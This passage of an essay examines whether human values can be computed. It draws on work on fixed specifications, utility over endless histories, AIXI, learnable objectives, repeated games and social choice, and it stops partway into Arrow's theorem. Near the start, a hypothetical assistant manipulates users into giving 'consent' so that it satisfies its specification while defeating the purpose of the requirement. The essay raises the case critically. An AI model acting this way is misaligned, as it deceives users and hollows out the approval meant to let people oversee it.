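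A program can easily represent such a case by scoring freedom and security separately and returning "neither" when each country is better in one respect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe the use of value concepts as a kind of computation. For example, people judge whether a research paper is novel by comparing it with existing knowledge, and whether an action is universalisable by simulating what would happen if everyone did it. They propose modelling a decision in three stages, in which a person evaluates the options by several concepts, weighs the results against each other where possible, and then chooses. They object to one way of specifying values and propose a more elaborate one.

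### Specifications that stop changing

Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, argues that no fixed specification is enough to keep an increasingly capable and autonomous AI system in line with human values. The argument combines three problems:

- Facts about what people choose don't settle what they ought to choose.
- Values such as liberty and equality have no common measure, as the philosopher Isaiah Berlin argued.
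- A powerful system changes the world, and with it the meaning of the concepts in its specification.

To illustrate the last problem, Spizzirri imagines an assistant that must obtain users' consent before doing anything important. Its designers defined consent as explicit approval. The assistant then becomes so good at building emotional rapport that users approve things they would otherwise have refused. Under its specification, this approval still counts as consent, even though the users were manipulated into giving it.

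Spizzirri thinks the known remedies undermine one another. For example, keeping several values separate avoids forcing them onto one scale, but it requires a list of values whose meanings stay the same. The problem arises when the specification stops responding to the activity it governs. Retraining the system every few months doesn't solve this, because it only replaces one fixed target with another. Spizzirri accepts fixed specifications for limited, supervised tools, and doesn't claim to have proved that a fixed specification can never work.

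Armstrong and Mindermann make the gap between facts and values precise, and no amount of computing power closes it. If some values have no common measure, as Berlin's pluralism holds, some conflicts between them may have no single right answer for a program to find. A program can respond to changing concepts by asking people about new kinds of cases and revising its categories, and it is still a program when it does so. The consent example is a good reason to keep asking, but an assistant that can manipulate users into approving its actions can probably influence their other answers too.

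### Is a complete utility function physically impossible?

Heylighen (2026) claims in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that nobody could ever specify a complete utility function, because no physically possible computer could evaluate all the options. A chess game with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns can unfold in 30⁶⁰ ways, or roughly 4 × 10⁸⁸. A 500-word answer drawn from a vocabulary of 10,000 words can take 10²⁰⁰⁰ forms. Heylighen calls the task of evaluating them all "absolutely uncomputable".

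Both numbers are finite, so the obstacle is time and memory. A function can be specified even when the number of options is very large. The rules of chess fit on a few pages and determine the result of every finished game. One line of code that counts the word "please" defines a score for each of the 10²⁰⁰⁰ answers. Checking every option to find the one with the highest score may be physically impossible.

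Heylighen has a better argument, based on ordinary choices. Someone buying a product may care about its price, safety, beauty and sustainability, and the list grows the longer they think. They can't say whether sustainability matters three times as much as safety or one and a half times. They are also unaware of many of the values that guide them, so they can't describe them to a programmer.

This supports the view that people can't write down their values, but Heylighen also thinks that large language models absorb many of them anyway. The models learn to continue human text, and the writers' values influence which continuations are likely. If that is right, a program can apply values that nobody has managed to state. However, Heylighen puts the probability that such a model would propose making paperclips out of human flesh at zero, which is too confident, because human text also contains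 plenty of cruelty that a model can learn.

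## Whether value can depend on an endless future

The value "Never let smallpox escape from a laboratory" is easy to state, but no amount of history can confirm that people have lived up to it, because an escape could always happen later. If the future has no end, a value like this depends on infinitely many facts, and a program that has to finish can check only finitely many of them.

### A button with no deadline

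In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, the AI researcher Abram Demski (2020) imagines an agent whose only task is to press a button. Pressing it is worth +10, whichever day the agent does it, and never pressing it is worth −10. The agent loses nothing by waiting one more day, but if it waits every day, it gets −10.

We can write a history of this world as an endless string of digits, with a 1 for each day on which the agent presses the button and a 0 for every other day. To compute the utility, a program can read the digits in order and print +10 when it reaches a 1. For the history 000…, with no 1 anywhere, it should print −10, but it never does, because it keeps reading in search of a 1.

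A better program can't fix this. Suppose one prints −10, or a number within 1 of it, for the all-zero history. It must do so after reading finitely many digits, say the first 1,000. Now give it the history in which the agent first presses the button on day 1,001. The program reads the same 1,000 digits and prints the same number, which is wrong by at least 19. Adding the agent's source code to the history wouldn't help in general, because determining from the code whether the agent ever presses the button can be as hard as the halting problem.

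The same reasoning applies to any utility function on endless histories. Suppose a program has read only the first n entries when it gives a value to within 0.01. Every history that begins with those entries gets the same answer, so the true values of any two such histories differ by at most 0.02. Mathematicians call a function continuous if, as here, a long enough shared beginning forces the values as close together as anyone likes. Every computable utility function on infinite histories is therefore continuous. The button's isn't, because two histories can agree for a billion days and still differ by 20. (The converse fails. A function that gives every history the same uncomputable number is continuous.)

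The button's utility is still limit-computable, since a program can print −10 at once and change it to +10 if the agent presses the button.

A table with two rows can compute the utility if the history is described by a single entry, either "pressed" or "never pressed". But the agent lives through its days one at a time, and there is no day on which it can learn that "never pressed" is the correct entry.

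Discontinuous values can also leave an agent without a best plan. In the original example, pressing the button today is as good as anything else. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give a version in which waiting increases the reward. If the agent first presses the button at step t, it earns 1 − 1/t, and if it never presses it, it earns nothing. Pressing at step 2 earns 0.5 and pressing at step 10 earns 0.9. Whichever step the agent chooses, the next one would have been better. Wyeth and Hutter prove that with a continuous utility function, a best policy (a rule for choosing actions) always exists in their model. This is a reason to want continuity even for an agent with unlimited computing power.

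### Expectations about events

Demski rejects a view he calls "reductive utility" rather than concluding that it is irrational to care about the button. On this view, a rational agent's preferences come from a computable function of complete physical descriptions of the world. The view is appealing because an agent seems to have to compute its utility function to use it. Demski replies that the agent only needs to know how good or bad various events would be, and how to revise those expectations as time passes.

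He takes this idea from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, whose theory relies on mathematics by Ethan Bolker. According to the encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, Leonard Savage's earlier theory distinguished acts, states of the world and consequences, whereas Jeffrey used a single collection of propositions. "I press the button today" is one proposition and "I never press the button" is another. Each has a probability P and an expected value V. If A and B can't both be true, the values must fit together like this:

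V(A or B) = (P(A)·V(A) + P(B)·V(B)) / (P(A) + P(B))

The Jeffrey–Bolker axioms don't require complete worlds. They assume that every proposition can be divided into more specific ones, so no description is ever complete. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Jeffrey and most decision theorists since have also held that an agent's preferences may have gaps, as long as the gaps can be filled in coherently.

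Suppose the agent starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button, 1/4 that it will first press it on day 1, 1/8 on day 2, and so on. If days go by without a press, its expectations change as follows:

| Days without a press | Probability of ever pressing | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/3 | −3.3 |
| 2 | 1/5 | −6 |
| 3 | 1/9 | −7.8 |
| 10 | 1/1,025 | −9.98 |

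Each row takes one line of arithmetic, and the agent never has to find out whether it will eventually press the button. "I press the button today" is worth +10 and waiting is worth less, so this agent presses it on day 1. The agent acts sensibly even though no program can compute the value it acts on from the history.

A drawback of this approach is that an agent's preferences don't determine a single probability function (Steele and Stefánsson, 2025, *Notes to Decision Theory*). Someone who knew all the agent's preferences might still be unable to tell what probability it assigns to pressing the button.

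### Kosoy's reply

In a review of Demski's essay, the AI researcher Vanessa Kosoy asks how often a utility function is uncomputable but all the expectations an agent needs are computable. The table above depends on a convenient choice of probabilities. Kosoy describes a different process, in which coin flips generate a random program at the beginning of time, and the button goes down on day n if that program halts after n steps.

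Anyone can simulate this process. The chance of a press on any particular day is also computable, because a program that runs for n steps can read at most n coin flips, which leaves finitely many cases to check. But the chance that the button is *ever* pressed is the chance that a random program halts. This number, Chaitin's constant (Ω), is uncomputable. With Demski's payoffs, the expected value is 20Ω − 10, so the agent can't compute that either.

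As with the sum over programs that halt on their own text, the agent can only approach Ω from below. If the button is worth more than a sure payoff offered in its place, the agent can eventually confirm this, but it has no general way to confirm that the button is worth less.

Kosoy's example shows that replacing worlds with events isn't enough to make a discontinuous value usable. Whether an agent can use it depends on what the agent believes about the process behind the button. Demski prefers a version of the idea based on logical induction, which needs only estimates that are hard to exploit, not exact expectations. He admits that this guarantees less. If delay brings some real benefit, such an agent could put off pressing the button forever while always believing there is a good chance that it will eventually press it, and nothing that happens on any particular day would prove that belief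 wrong.

Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utility functions, and thinks researchers should understand the computable ones well before they generalise. This is reasonable advice about research but less convincing as a claim about human values, since people who want smallpox never to escape didn't form that wish by generalising a theory. A defender of computable utilities could reply that these people really mean "not for an extremely long time", and some of them may. But the defender would then have to say how long, and few people would accept an escape the day after that period ended.

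### Rules that always stop

Bhardwaj and Chatterjee (2026), in *Decisions over Sequences*, study choices by people who meet their options one at a time. They show what a program can do with an endless sequence of options if it must always give an answer. Suppose a housing officer has one flat to give away and an endless queue of applicants, each in low, moderate or urgent need. The rule "choose someone with the greatest need that ever appears in the queue" isn't computable, because as long as nobody in urgent need has turned up, the officer has to keep waiting, possibly forever. A computable rule is "take the first urgent applicant, but if there is none among the first twenty, take the neediest of those twenty".

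Bhardwaj and Chatterjee prove that a rule is computable exactly when it is a stopping rule, which means that every sequence has a point after which no later term could change the decision. That point may vary from one sequence to another, but their main theorem shows that each stopping rule has a fixed deadline by which it has decided on every sequence.

To prove this, suppose a rule always stops but has no such deadline. Then there are infinitely many queues on which it stops later and later. Only three levels of need exist, so infinitely many of these queues begin with the same level. Infinitely many of those also agree about the second applicant, and so on. Together, the shared levels form one endless queue. The rule must stop on this queue too, say after 50 applicants. But infinitely many of the late-stopping queues begin with the same 50 levels of need, so the rule must stop on them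 by that point. This contradicts the fact that it stops later and later on those queues.

A computable rule for endless sequences can therefore be written as a finite table. If there are three levels of need and the rule must decide by the twentieth applicant, the table needs at most 3²⁰ rows, or about 3.5 billion. A machine with a fixed, finite memory can apply the rule.

This severely restricts moral verdicts. If a program classifies every endless history as "acceptable" or "unacceptable", there is a fixed day after which nothing, including the end of the world, can change its verdict. A program that gives approximate numerical values can take every day into account, but for each margin of error there is a day after which nothing can change the value by more than that margin.

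The theorem needs all of its assumptions:

- The number of alternatives must be finite. If applicants could have any whole number of points, the rule "read the first applicant's score, then look at that many more people" would always stop but have no deadline.
- Every sequence must be possible. If an urgent applicant were guaranteed to arrive eventually, "wait for the first urgent applicant" would always stop, again with no deadline.
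- The rule must stop on every sequence, and not just with probability 1. Standard economic models of job search drop this requirement and let a worker hold out for a good enough wage, however long that takes.

### Learning an objective to any accuracy

A machine may also have to learn how to act on a value in surroundings it doesn't know. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error to get a high score. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023) consider objectives that give a score to every endless path of states and actions. In *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable*, they prove that an agent can learn any computable objective of this kind to any chosen accuracy. For example, if the designer chooses a margin of 0.01 and a confidence of 99%, then after a limited amount of practice the agent will have at least a 99% chance of finding a policy whose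 expected score is within 0.01 of the best possible. The limit on practice depends on the objective, the margin, the confidence and the number of states and actions, but not on the unknown probabilities in the environment.

The proof replaces the endless task with a finite one:

1. A computable objective is continuous, so for any margin there is a horizon H such that nothing after step H changes the score by more than that margin.
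2. A program can find H. It tries 1, 2, 3 and so on, runs the objective on every possible path of that length, and stops when the objective no longer asks to see a later step. The argument about the housing queue shows that this search ends.
3. The agent treats the score as a single reward that arrives at step H, and fills in the unseen remainder of the path in some fixed way. An existing algorithm can learn tasks of this kind.

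The theorem assumes finitely many states and actions, and fixed probabilities for what each action leads to. It also assumes the agent can return to the starting state at any time, which is easy in a simulator but impossible when treating a patient. The theorem doesn't guarantee fast learning. Its proof treats each history as a separate state, and with ten states, four actions and a horizon of 66 steps, there are more than 10¹⁰⁵ histories. Much faster methods exist for many particular objectives.

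Every computable objective can be learned, but so can some that aren't computable. Yang and colleagues construct an objective that gives 0 to the path abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 to every other path. This objective is discontinuous and therefore not computable, but an agent that ignores the past will never produce that path, so it gets the best score without learning anything.

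The standard objective in reinforcement learning adds up rewards but gives less weight to later ones. With a discount factor of 0.9, each reward counts for 90% of what it would have counted for one step earlier. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, everything after the first H steps contributes at most

0.9ᴴ + 0.9ᴴ⁺¹ + … = 0.9ᴴ / (1 − 0.9) = 10 × 0.9ᴴ.

To keep the total that later steps can add below 0.01, we need 0.9ᴴ < 0.001, so H must be greater than ln(0.001)/ln(0.9) ≈ 65.6. This means 66 steps are enough, since after 65 the rest could still add almost 0.011. A more patient agent needs a longer horizon, 917 steps for a discount factor of 0.99 and 11,508 for 0.999, and without discounting there is no such bound.

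### "Never" and "eventually"

Many serious moral aims have no deadline and give the distant future no less weight than the present. People want humanity never to go extinct and no state ever to use nuclear weapons again. They also want some things to happen eventually, such as the release of a political prisoner or the repayment of a debt. A finite stretch of history can show that a "never" has failed or that an "eventually" has succeeded, but it cannot show that a "never" will always hold or that an "eventually" will go unmet. No finite stretch can settle "One day there will be lasting peace" either way, because a century of peace may end in war and a century of war may end in permanent peace. If the future had a known last day, a program could settle all of these by waiting until then.

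Such aims are also hard to learn. Suppose a laboratory wants to destroy its last smallpox samples without letting the virus escape. Each day it follows protocol A or protocol B. One of them has a small daily chance, p, of safely destroying the samples, and the other has the same chance of letting the virus escape. On all other days nothing happens, and nobody knows which protocol is which.

If an agent practises in a perfect simulator for a million days and p is one in a billion, it has a 99.9% chance of seeing nothing happen. It then has to guess which protocol is right, and if it guesses wrong and sticks to that protocol, the virus will escape with probability 1. More practice would help, but p could be too small for any amount the designers allow to be enough. To pick the right protocol 90% of the time, the agent needs at least 1,609 days of practice if p is one in a thousand, and about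 1.6 million if p is one in a million.

*On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses a pair of environments like this to prove that no algorithm can guarantee near-optimal behaviour for "never reach this state" or "eventually reach that state" after an amount of practice fixed in advance. More generally, an agent can learn an aim written in linear temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually", with this guarantee only if some fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether the aim has been met.

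### The price of a horizon

Discounting makes the laboratory's problem learnable by making the expected loss from choosing the wrong protocol tiny. Suppose an escape on day k counts as a loss of 0.9ᵏ and p is one in a million. Following the wrong protocol forever then has an expected loss of about 0.000009, even though an escape is certain eventually. An agent with a margin of 0.01 can choose either protocol and still count as nearly optimal.

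Discounting also changes the goal of eventually reaching an outcome. As Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, an agent that first reaches its goal at step k earns only γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor. Suppose one plan is certain to rescue some trapped miners at step 20, and another has a 20% chance of rescuing them at step 1 and otherwise fails. With γ = 0.9, the certain rescue is worth 0.12 and the gamble 0.18, so the agent chooses the gamble. A discount factor closer to 1 would reverse this choice, but Palasamudram and colleagues cite a proof that no general translation of such goals into discounted rewards preserves optimal or even near-optimal behaviour.

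Over long periods the effect is extreme. If each step is a year and the factor is 0.9, losing every reward from year 100 onwards reduces the total value by less than 0.0003. The agent would accept that loss in return for an extra 0.001 today. This doesn't match what people mean by "never", whether or not it is fair to later generations.

Some discounting is defensible. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance of human extinction, which would leave nobody for the virus to harm. An annual discount factor of 0.99 then reflects only the probability that an escape would hurt someone, without treating later victims as less important. But this argument justifies only a factor that matches the real risk. It also assumes that the agent can't affect that risk, even though preventing extinction is one of the aims in question.

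Another way to make an aim learnable is to let "never" expire. Michael Littman and colleagues proposed a logic in which each "always" or "eventually" has a fixed chance of lapsing at every step. Yang and colleagues prove that such aims are computable and therefore learnable. But if "never let the virus escape" has a 1% chance of lapsing each day, the chance that it is still in force after 459 days is less than 1%, and an escape after it lapses doesn't count against the agent. The same defect is easier to see with a fixed deadline. An agent that must prevent an escape for 100 years has no reason to prefer a container that lasts 200 years to one that lasts 100.

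We can keep the original aim if we accept a weaker guarantee. Palasamudram and colleagues' algorithm works in stages, using a guess for the smallest probability in the environment that starts at 1/2 and halves at each stage. If the true figure is one in a thousand, the guess is low enough from stage 10 onwards. The algorithm's accuracy and confidence requirements also become stricter over time. They prove that, with probability 1, it produces only optimal policies from some stage onwards. But it gives no signal when it reaches that stage, so the laboratory wouldn't know when to start trusting it.

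Knowing more about the environment helps much more than a better algorithm. If the laboratory knew the smallest possible value of p, it could work out how much practice is enough. A complete list of what each protocol can and can't lead to would help even more. A program could then search a finite map of the possible states for a policy that keeps the virus contained forever, without knowing any of the probabilities. If protocol A can't lead to an escape, the laboratory should follow it, and can know this without watching an endless future.

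## Whether the best action can be computed once the values are given

A program may be able to calculate the value of every option to any accuracy and still be unable to pick the best one, even with only two options and a finite future.

### Two options that may be exactly equal

Suppose a hospital must choose between treatments A and B in cases numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. A is always worth 0.5. The value of B in case n depends on what program n does when it runs on its own text:

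- If the program halts after T steps and outputs 0, B is worth 0.5 + 1/2ᵀ.
- If it halts after T steps with any other output, B is worth 0.5 − 1/2ᵀ.
- If it never halts, B is worth exactly 0.5.

Anyone can compute B's value as accurately as they like. For example, if program n is still running after 20 steps, the value is within one millionth of 0.5.

But no program picks a best treatment in every case, even though either choice counts as right when the two are equal. Suppose a program called Chooser did. We could then write a program D that takes the text of any program, runs Chooser on that program's case, and outputs 1 if the answer is B and 0 if the answer is A. In D's own case there is no tie, because D halts, and Chooser must get the answer wrong. If Chooser picks B, D outputs 1, which makes B the worse treatment. If Chooser picks A, D outputs 0, which makes B the better one.

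Choosing between two treatments is harder than estimating their values because an estimate can be slightly off, but the choice has to switch from one treatment to the other at the point where their values cross.

A real hospital would accept a treatment that is close to the best. If it estimates each treatment's value to within 0.005 and chooses the one with the higher estimate, its choice is at most 0.01 worse than the best. More precise estimates can make this margin as small as the hospital likes, but not zero.

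### AIXI and the arithmetical hierarchy

In 2000, the AI researcher Marcus Hutter proposed AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent. Unlike the hospital, which knows how its treatments' values arise, AIXI starts without knowing how its world works. At each step it acts, then receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The rewards are its values, and somebody else has fixed them. AIXI considers every environment that a program could generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. It revises the weights after each observation and always takes the action with the highest expected total of discounted rewards.

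To measure how far AIXI is from being computable, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, use the arithmetical hierarchy. This scale ranks problems by how often their definitions switch between "there is" and "for every":

1. There is a step at which program P halts.
2. For every input, there is a step at which P halts.
3. There is a number such that, for every larger input, there is a step at which P halts.

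A machine that could look up all the answers at one level still couldn't decide every problem at the next. A problem is limit-computable if a program could solve it given the answers at the first level. Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent should be at least limit-computable, because otherwise no ordinary program can approach its choices.

They prove that AIXI isn't computable, whichever programming language determines the weights. Suppose a program computed AIXI's choices. Some environment could then run that program at every step. It gives no reward while the agent does what the program predicts, but once the agent does anything else, it gives a reward of 1 at every later step. AIXI gives this environment some weight, say one in a million. As long as AIXI follows the prediction, it gets no reward and learns to expect none, so its expected average reward eventually falls below one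 in a million. But deviating has an expected average reward of at least one in a million, because the environment has kept at least its original weight and would give a reward of 1 from then on. AIXI would therefore deviate, so the program didn't compute its choices.

### Settling for nearly the best

Allowing a small margin of error solved the hospital's problem. It helps less with AIXI, and how much it helps depends on how one defines expected reward.

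| Situation | Best action | Nearly best action |
|---|---|---|
| Known computable environment that never ends | Limit-computable | Computable |
| Unknown environment, original definition | Not limit-computable for some languages | Not limit-computable for some languages |
| Unknown environment, revised definition | Not computable | Limit-computable |

The original definition of AIXI counts only rewards in futures that go on forever. Suppose one action earns a reward of 1 and then the world ends, while another earns 0.01 and the world continues with no further reward. Original AIXI chooses the second. To apply this rule, a program has to determine whether an environment ever stops producing observations, which resembles determining whether a program halts on every input. Leike and Hutter's revised definition counts each reward when it arrives. Because no reward is negative, looking further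 ahead can then only add to the total, and a program's estimates eventually settle.

Even with the revised definition, finding a nearly best action is undecidable for some programming languages. Leike and Hutter prove results of this kind by designing a language that gives most of the weight to one environment. At some point in this environment, the agent must choose between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1/2 at every later step. The second gives a reward of 1 at every later step if a certain program halts, but if the program runs forever, the environment hangs and gives no reward. An agent that comes within 1/9 of the best expected reward must take the second action exactly when the program halts. Their proof doesn't establish that a more natural language has the same problem.

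The limit-computable version comes closest to a perfect agent of any in the paper, and its margin of error can shrink towards zero over time. But someone who runs it, like the nurse in front of the screen, can't tell whether its answer is final.

Real decision makers consider a short list of hypotheses rather than every computable environment. Each hypothesis yields a prediction in a known time, so a program can find a nearly best action. But these decision makers are not protected against the environment in Leike and Hutter's proof. Because a real agent's choices are computable, some environment can simulate the agent and reward only the actions it doesn't take. The agent must have left that environment off its list or given it too little weight to affect its choices.

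### Values without an upper limit

AIXI's rewards never exceed 1. If value has no upper limit, the expected value of an action may not exist, which leaves nothing to compute. Extending a result from 2007, de Blanc (2009), in *Convergence of Expected Utility For Universal AI*, proved that this happens under four assumptions:

- The agent gives every computable environment a probability above zero.
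- A program can calculate a positive lower limit for each of these probabilities from the environment's description.
- Utility depends on the agent's complete sequence of observations.
- For any number, however large, some finite series of observations guarantees a utility above it, and a program can find such a series.

Under these assumptions, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If utility also has no lower limit, in the same sense, then every policy's expected utility is undefined.

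The reason is that possible benefits grow faster than probabilities shrink. Suppose a foundation counts each life saved as one unit, and considers the hypothesis that a grant will save 9^(9^(9^9)) lives. A programmer can write that number as "9**9**9**9", which is ten characters, or 80 bits. If each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, those 80 bits divide the probability by about 10²⁴. But the number of lives is so large that its digit count is itself a number with about 370 million digits.

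Other short programs print far larger numbers. The largest number that programs of a given length can print grows faster than any computable function of the length, but under the second assumption the probabilities can't shrink that fast. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute at least 1 each to the expected utility, so the sum doesn't converge. Gathering evidence doesn't help, because infinitely many such hypotheses fit any finite set of observations.

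The foundation could avoid this by putting an upper limit on utility. For example, it could value N saved lives at N/(N + 1 billion), which is always less than 1. Expected utilities then exist, but lives no longer count equally. The first billion are worth 0.5 and the second billion add only 0.17. The foundation would also rather save a billion people for certain than take a 49% chance of saving any larger number.

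In practice most people ignore very improbable hypotheses, which violates the first assumption. This makes their decisions depend on how they divide up the possibilities. Suppose the foundation ignores anything less likely than one in a billion. A flood with a probability of one in a million counts, but if the foundation's experts describe it as 2,000 equally likely floods, each has a probability of one in two billion and the foundation ignores them all. Also, ordinary updating on evidence can never raise a hypothesis's probability if it starts at exactly zero.

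De Blanc suspects that the third assumption is the most questionable, because it resembles caring about your perception of your family instead of your family. But dropping it wouldn't obviously help, because a short program can describe a world with that many lives in it as easily as it can describe the observations.

The reasoning behind the housing officer's deadline also implies that, if only finitely many observations are possible at each step, every computable utility function on endless histories has an upper limit. In that case, if someone counts every life equally, without limit, no program can compute that person's values from the history, even approximately.

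### Plans of any length

A decision maker may know exactly how the world works but not what state it is in. Suppose engineers can send commands to a space probe that no longer replies. The probe has finitely many states, and the engineers know the probability that each command will move it from any state to any other. They want a sequence of commands that has more than a 90% chance of restoring contact. Success counts as 1 and failure as 0, so utility is bounded.

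A program can calculate the chance of success for any given sequence, so whether a good enough sequence exists is semi-decidable, like whether the railway software is malicious. The survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) reports that Madani and colleagues proved in 1999 that this kind of planning is undecidable, even though it is the simplest case, in which the planner observes nothing. Planning with partial observations includes this case, so it is undecidable too.

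A machine with finitely many states can cause this because the engineers have to track a list of probabilities, one for each state, and there are infinitely many possible lists. As the plan gets longer, the probabilities can become ever more finely divided, so they can store an unlimited amount of information, much like a Turing machine's tape. If the probe reported its exact state after every command, the problem would be tractable.

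In practice, engineers would limit the length of a plan to, say, 1,000 commands. The problem is then decidable, though the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the limit. Engineers may still miss a longer plan that would have worked. No program can calculate, for every such problem, a limit that is certain to be high enough, because such a program would make the original problem decidable.

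Another option is to restrict how much a plan may remember. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) studies POMDPs, which are decision problems in which the agent sees only part of the situation. It shows that one related question is decidable for policies with a small memory, namely whether the chance of reaching the goal can come as close to certainty as one likes. But a policy with more memory might succeed where all of these fail.

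### Opponents who set tests

When other people are choosing too, even complete knowledge of their strategies may not be enough to compute the best action. Suppose two factories share a lake, and each decides every month whether to treat its waste or dump it. If both treat it, each scores 3. If both dump it, each scores 1. If only one dumps, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma repeated forever, and each factory wants the highest long-run average score.

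Factory 1 has a copy of the program that Factory 2 follows:

1. Months 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on are tests. The test in month 2ᵗ is about program t running on its own text. The right answer is "treat" if the program halts and outputs 0, and "dump" if it halts with any other output. If it never halts, both answers are right.
2. Factory 2 keeps running all the programs it has asked about. If it discovers that Factory 1 gave a wrong answer, it dumps its waste from then on.
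3. Until that happens, it treats its waste every month.

Factory 1's best response is to pass every test and dump in all other months. This averages 4, because the tests become too rare to affect the average. But no program can play this way. As with the hospital's treatments, we can write a program that computes what Factory 1 will answer in the program's own test, then outputs whatever makes that answer wrong. Factory 2 will eventually discover the mistake, because an answer can be wrong only if the program halts. From then on, Factory 1 scores at most 1 a month. Every computable strategy therefore averages at most 1 when 4 is possible, and settling for slightly less than the best average doesn't help.

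This strategy simplifies those that Dargaj and Simonsen (2020) use in *A Complete Characterization of Infinitely Repeated Two-Player Games having Computable Strategies* to find out which games have the problem. They show that a game has the problem exactly when the opponent can lower the best score available to the player. Rock-paper-scissors doesn't have it, because a player who can run the opponent's program can always make the winning move.

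The original result for the prisoner's dilemma comes from Knoblauch's *Computable Strategies for Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1994), which also contains a strategy with no best response, computable or not. In a version suggested by Dargaj and Simonsen's construction, Factory 2 dumps every month until Factory 1 first treats its waste, in month t. After that, Factory 2 dumps only in months that are multiples of t + 1. Factory 1 can then average 2.5 if it first treats its waste in month 1, 3.7 if in month 9 and 3.97 if in month 99. A longer wait always allows a higher average, but if Factory 1 never treats its waste, it averages only 1.

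Discounting, which makes later rounds count for less, removes much of the difficulty. A player who knows the opponent's program can then calculate a nearly best response by looking far enough ahead. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games* (Nachbar and Zame, 1996) proves that some computable strategies still have no computable best response, even with discounting. Discounting also has its usual drawback, which is that the player hardly cares about a punishment in the distant future.

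We can also assume that the opponent has a fixed, finite memory, as every physical opponent does. In *Optimality and Domination in Repeated Games with Bounded Players*, Fortnow and Whang describe a computable strategy that eventually plays as well as possible against any such opponent, without knowing which one it faces. Before then, it can make mistakes that the opponent never forgives. Learning can also take extremely long. For example, an opponent with 31 internal states can dump until it sees one particular sequence of 30 moves, and any strategy will leave at least one such sequence untried for the first billion months.

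If we limit the opponent's speed instead of its memory, there may be no computable response that is nearly optimal. Fortnow and Whang construct such an opponent, which always moves within a polynomial number of steps. The result holds even if we ignore the player's opening moves and judge only its play from the position they lead to.

### Players who predict each other

Factory 1 could read Factory 2's program, but Factory 2 didn't try to predict Factory 1. Suppose instead that both sides try to predict each other. A company must hide its toxic waste at one of two sites, and an inspector can visit only one. The inspector wants to visit the site with the waste, and the company wants to prevent that. If each runs the other's program to predict the other's choice, the inspector's program simulates the company's, which simulates the inspector's, and so on, so neither finishes.

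No deterministic prediction could be right for both a company hiding waste and the inspector looking for it. If the company knows the inspector will visit the north site, it hides the waste at the south site. But if the inspector can predict that, the inspector goes south. Having the answers to the halting problem wouldn't help, because they cover only ordinary programs, not programs that can look up those answers.

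*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) proposes a different kind of lookup. A reflective oracle answers questions of the form "Is the probability that this program outputs 1 greater than p?", even if the program calls the same oracle. It must answer correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

This exception prevents a contradiction. A program could query the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle always answered "yes", the program would never output 1, so the answer would be wrong. If it always answered "no", the program would always output 1, so that answer would be wrong too. But if the oracle answers by tossing a fair coin, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where a random answer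 is allowed.

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions whose utilities, u₁ and u₂, lie between 0 and 1. The agent writes a program that outputs 1 with probability (u₁ − u₂ + 1)/2 and asks the oracle whether this probability is greater than 1/2. If the utilities are 0.75 and 0.70, the probability is 0.525, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes the first action. If the utilities are equal, the oracle may answer at random, which does no harm because the actions are equally good. The hospital could therefore choose between its treatments without finding out whether they were tied.

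Fallenstein and colleagues prove that agents who choose like this always play a Nash equilibrium. For example, the inspector and the company each pick either site half the time. When rewards are discounted, the best response to a strategy that uses the oracle is another strategy that uses it. Nachbar and Zame had shown that this doesn't hold for ordinary programs, because the best response to a program may be a strategy that no program can carry out.

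However, no reflective oracle is computable, since it would solve the hospital's problem. The original proof that these oracles exist also gave no way of constructing one. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2016 proof that some of them are limit-computable. It describes limit-computable players who initially know neither the game nor their opponents. Each player picks a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts as if the hypothesis were true for a while, and then picks again. In any computable game, the probability that a player is acting within a chosen margin of its best response approaches 1.

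These players must all use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues admit that this requirement is hard to justify, but suggest that it may be reasonable for members of a common culture. Suppose two ambulances meet on a narrow road and can pass safely if both drivers keep left or both keep right. One reflective oracle could lead both drivers to keep left and another could lead both to keep right, so they may crash if they consult different oracles.

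## Whether the values of many people or generations can be combined by a computable rule

The nine members of a foundation's board each rank three projects, and they want one ranking for the whole board.

| Members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Clinic | Road | School |
| 3 | Road | School | Clinic |
| 2 | School | Clinic | Road |

The clinic beats the road by 6 votes to 3, the road beats the school by 7 to 2, and the school beats the clinic by 5 to 4. These majorities form a cycle, so voting on one pair at a time doesn't produce a ranking.

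### Finitely many people

In 1950, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no clever rule fully escapes this sort of trouble. Eastaugh (2024), in *Arrow's Theorem, Ultrafilters, and Reverse Mathematics*, states the theorem for finitely many voters and at least three options. No rule can turn every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking and also meet these three conditions:

- Unanimity: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
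- Independence: how the group ranks two options depends only on how the voters rank those two.
- No dictator: there is no voter whose strict preferences always become the group's.

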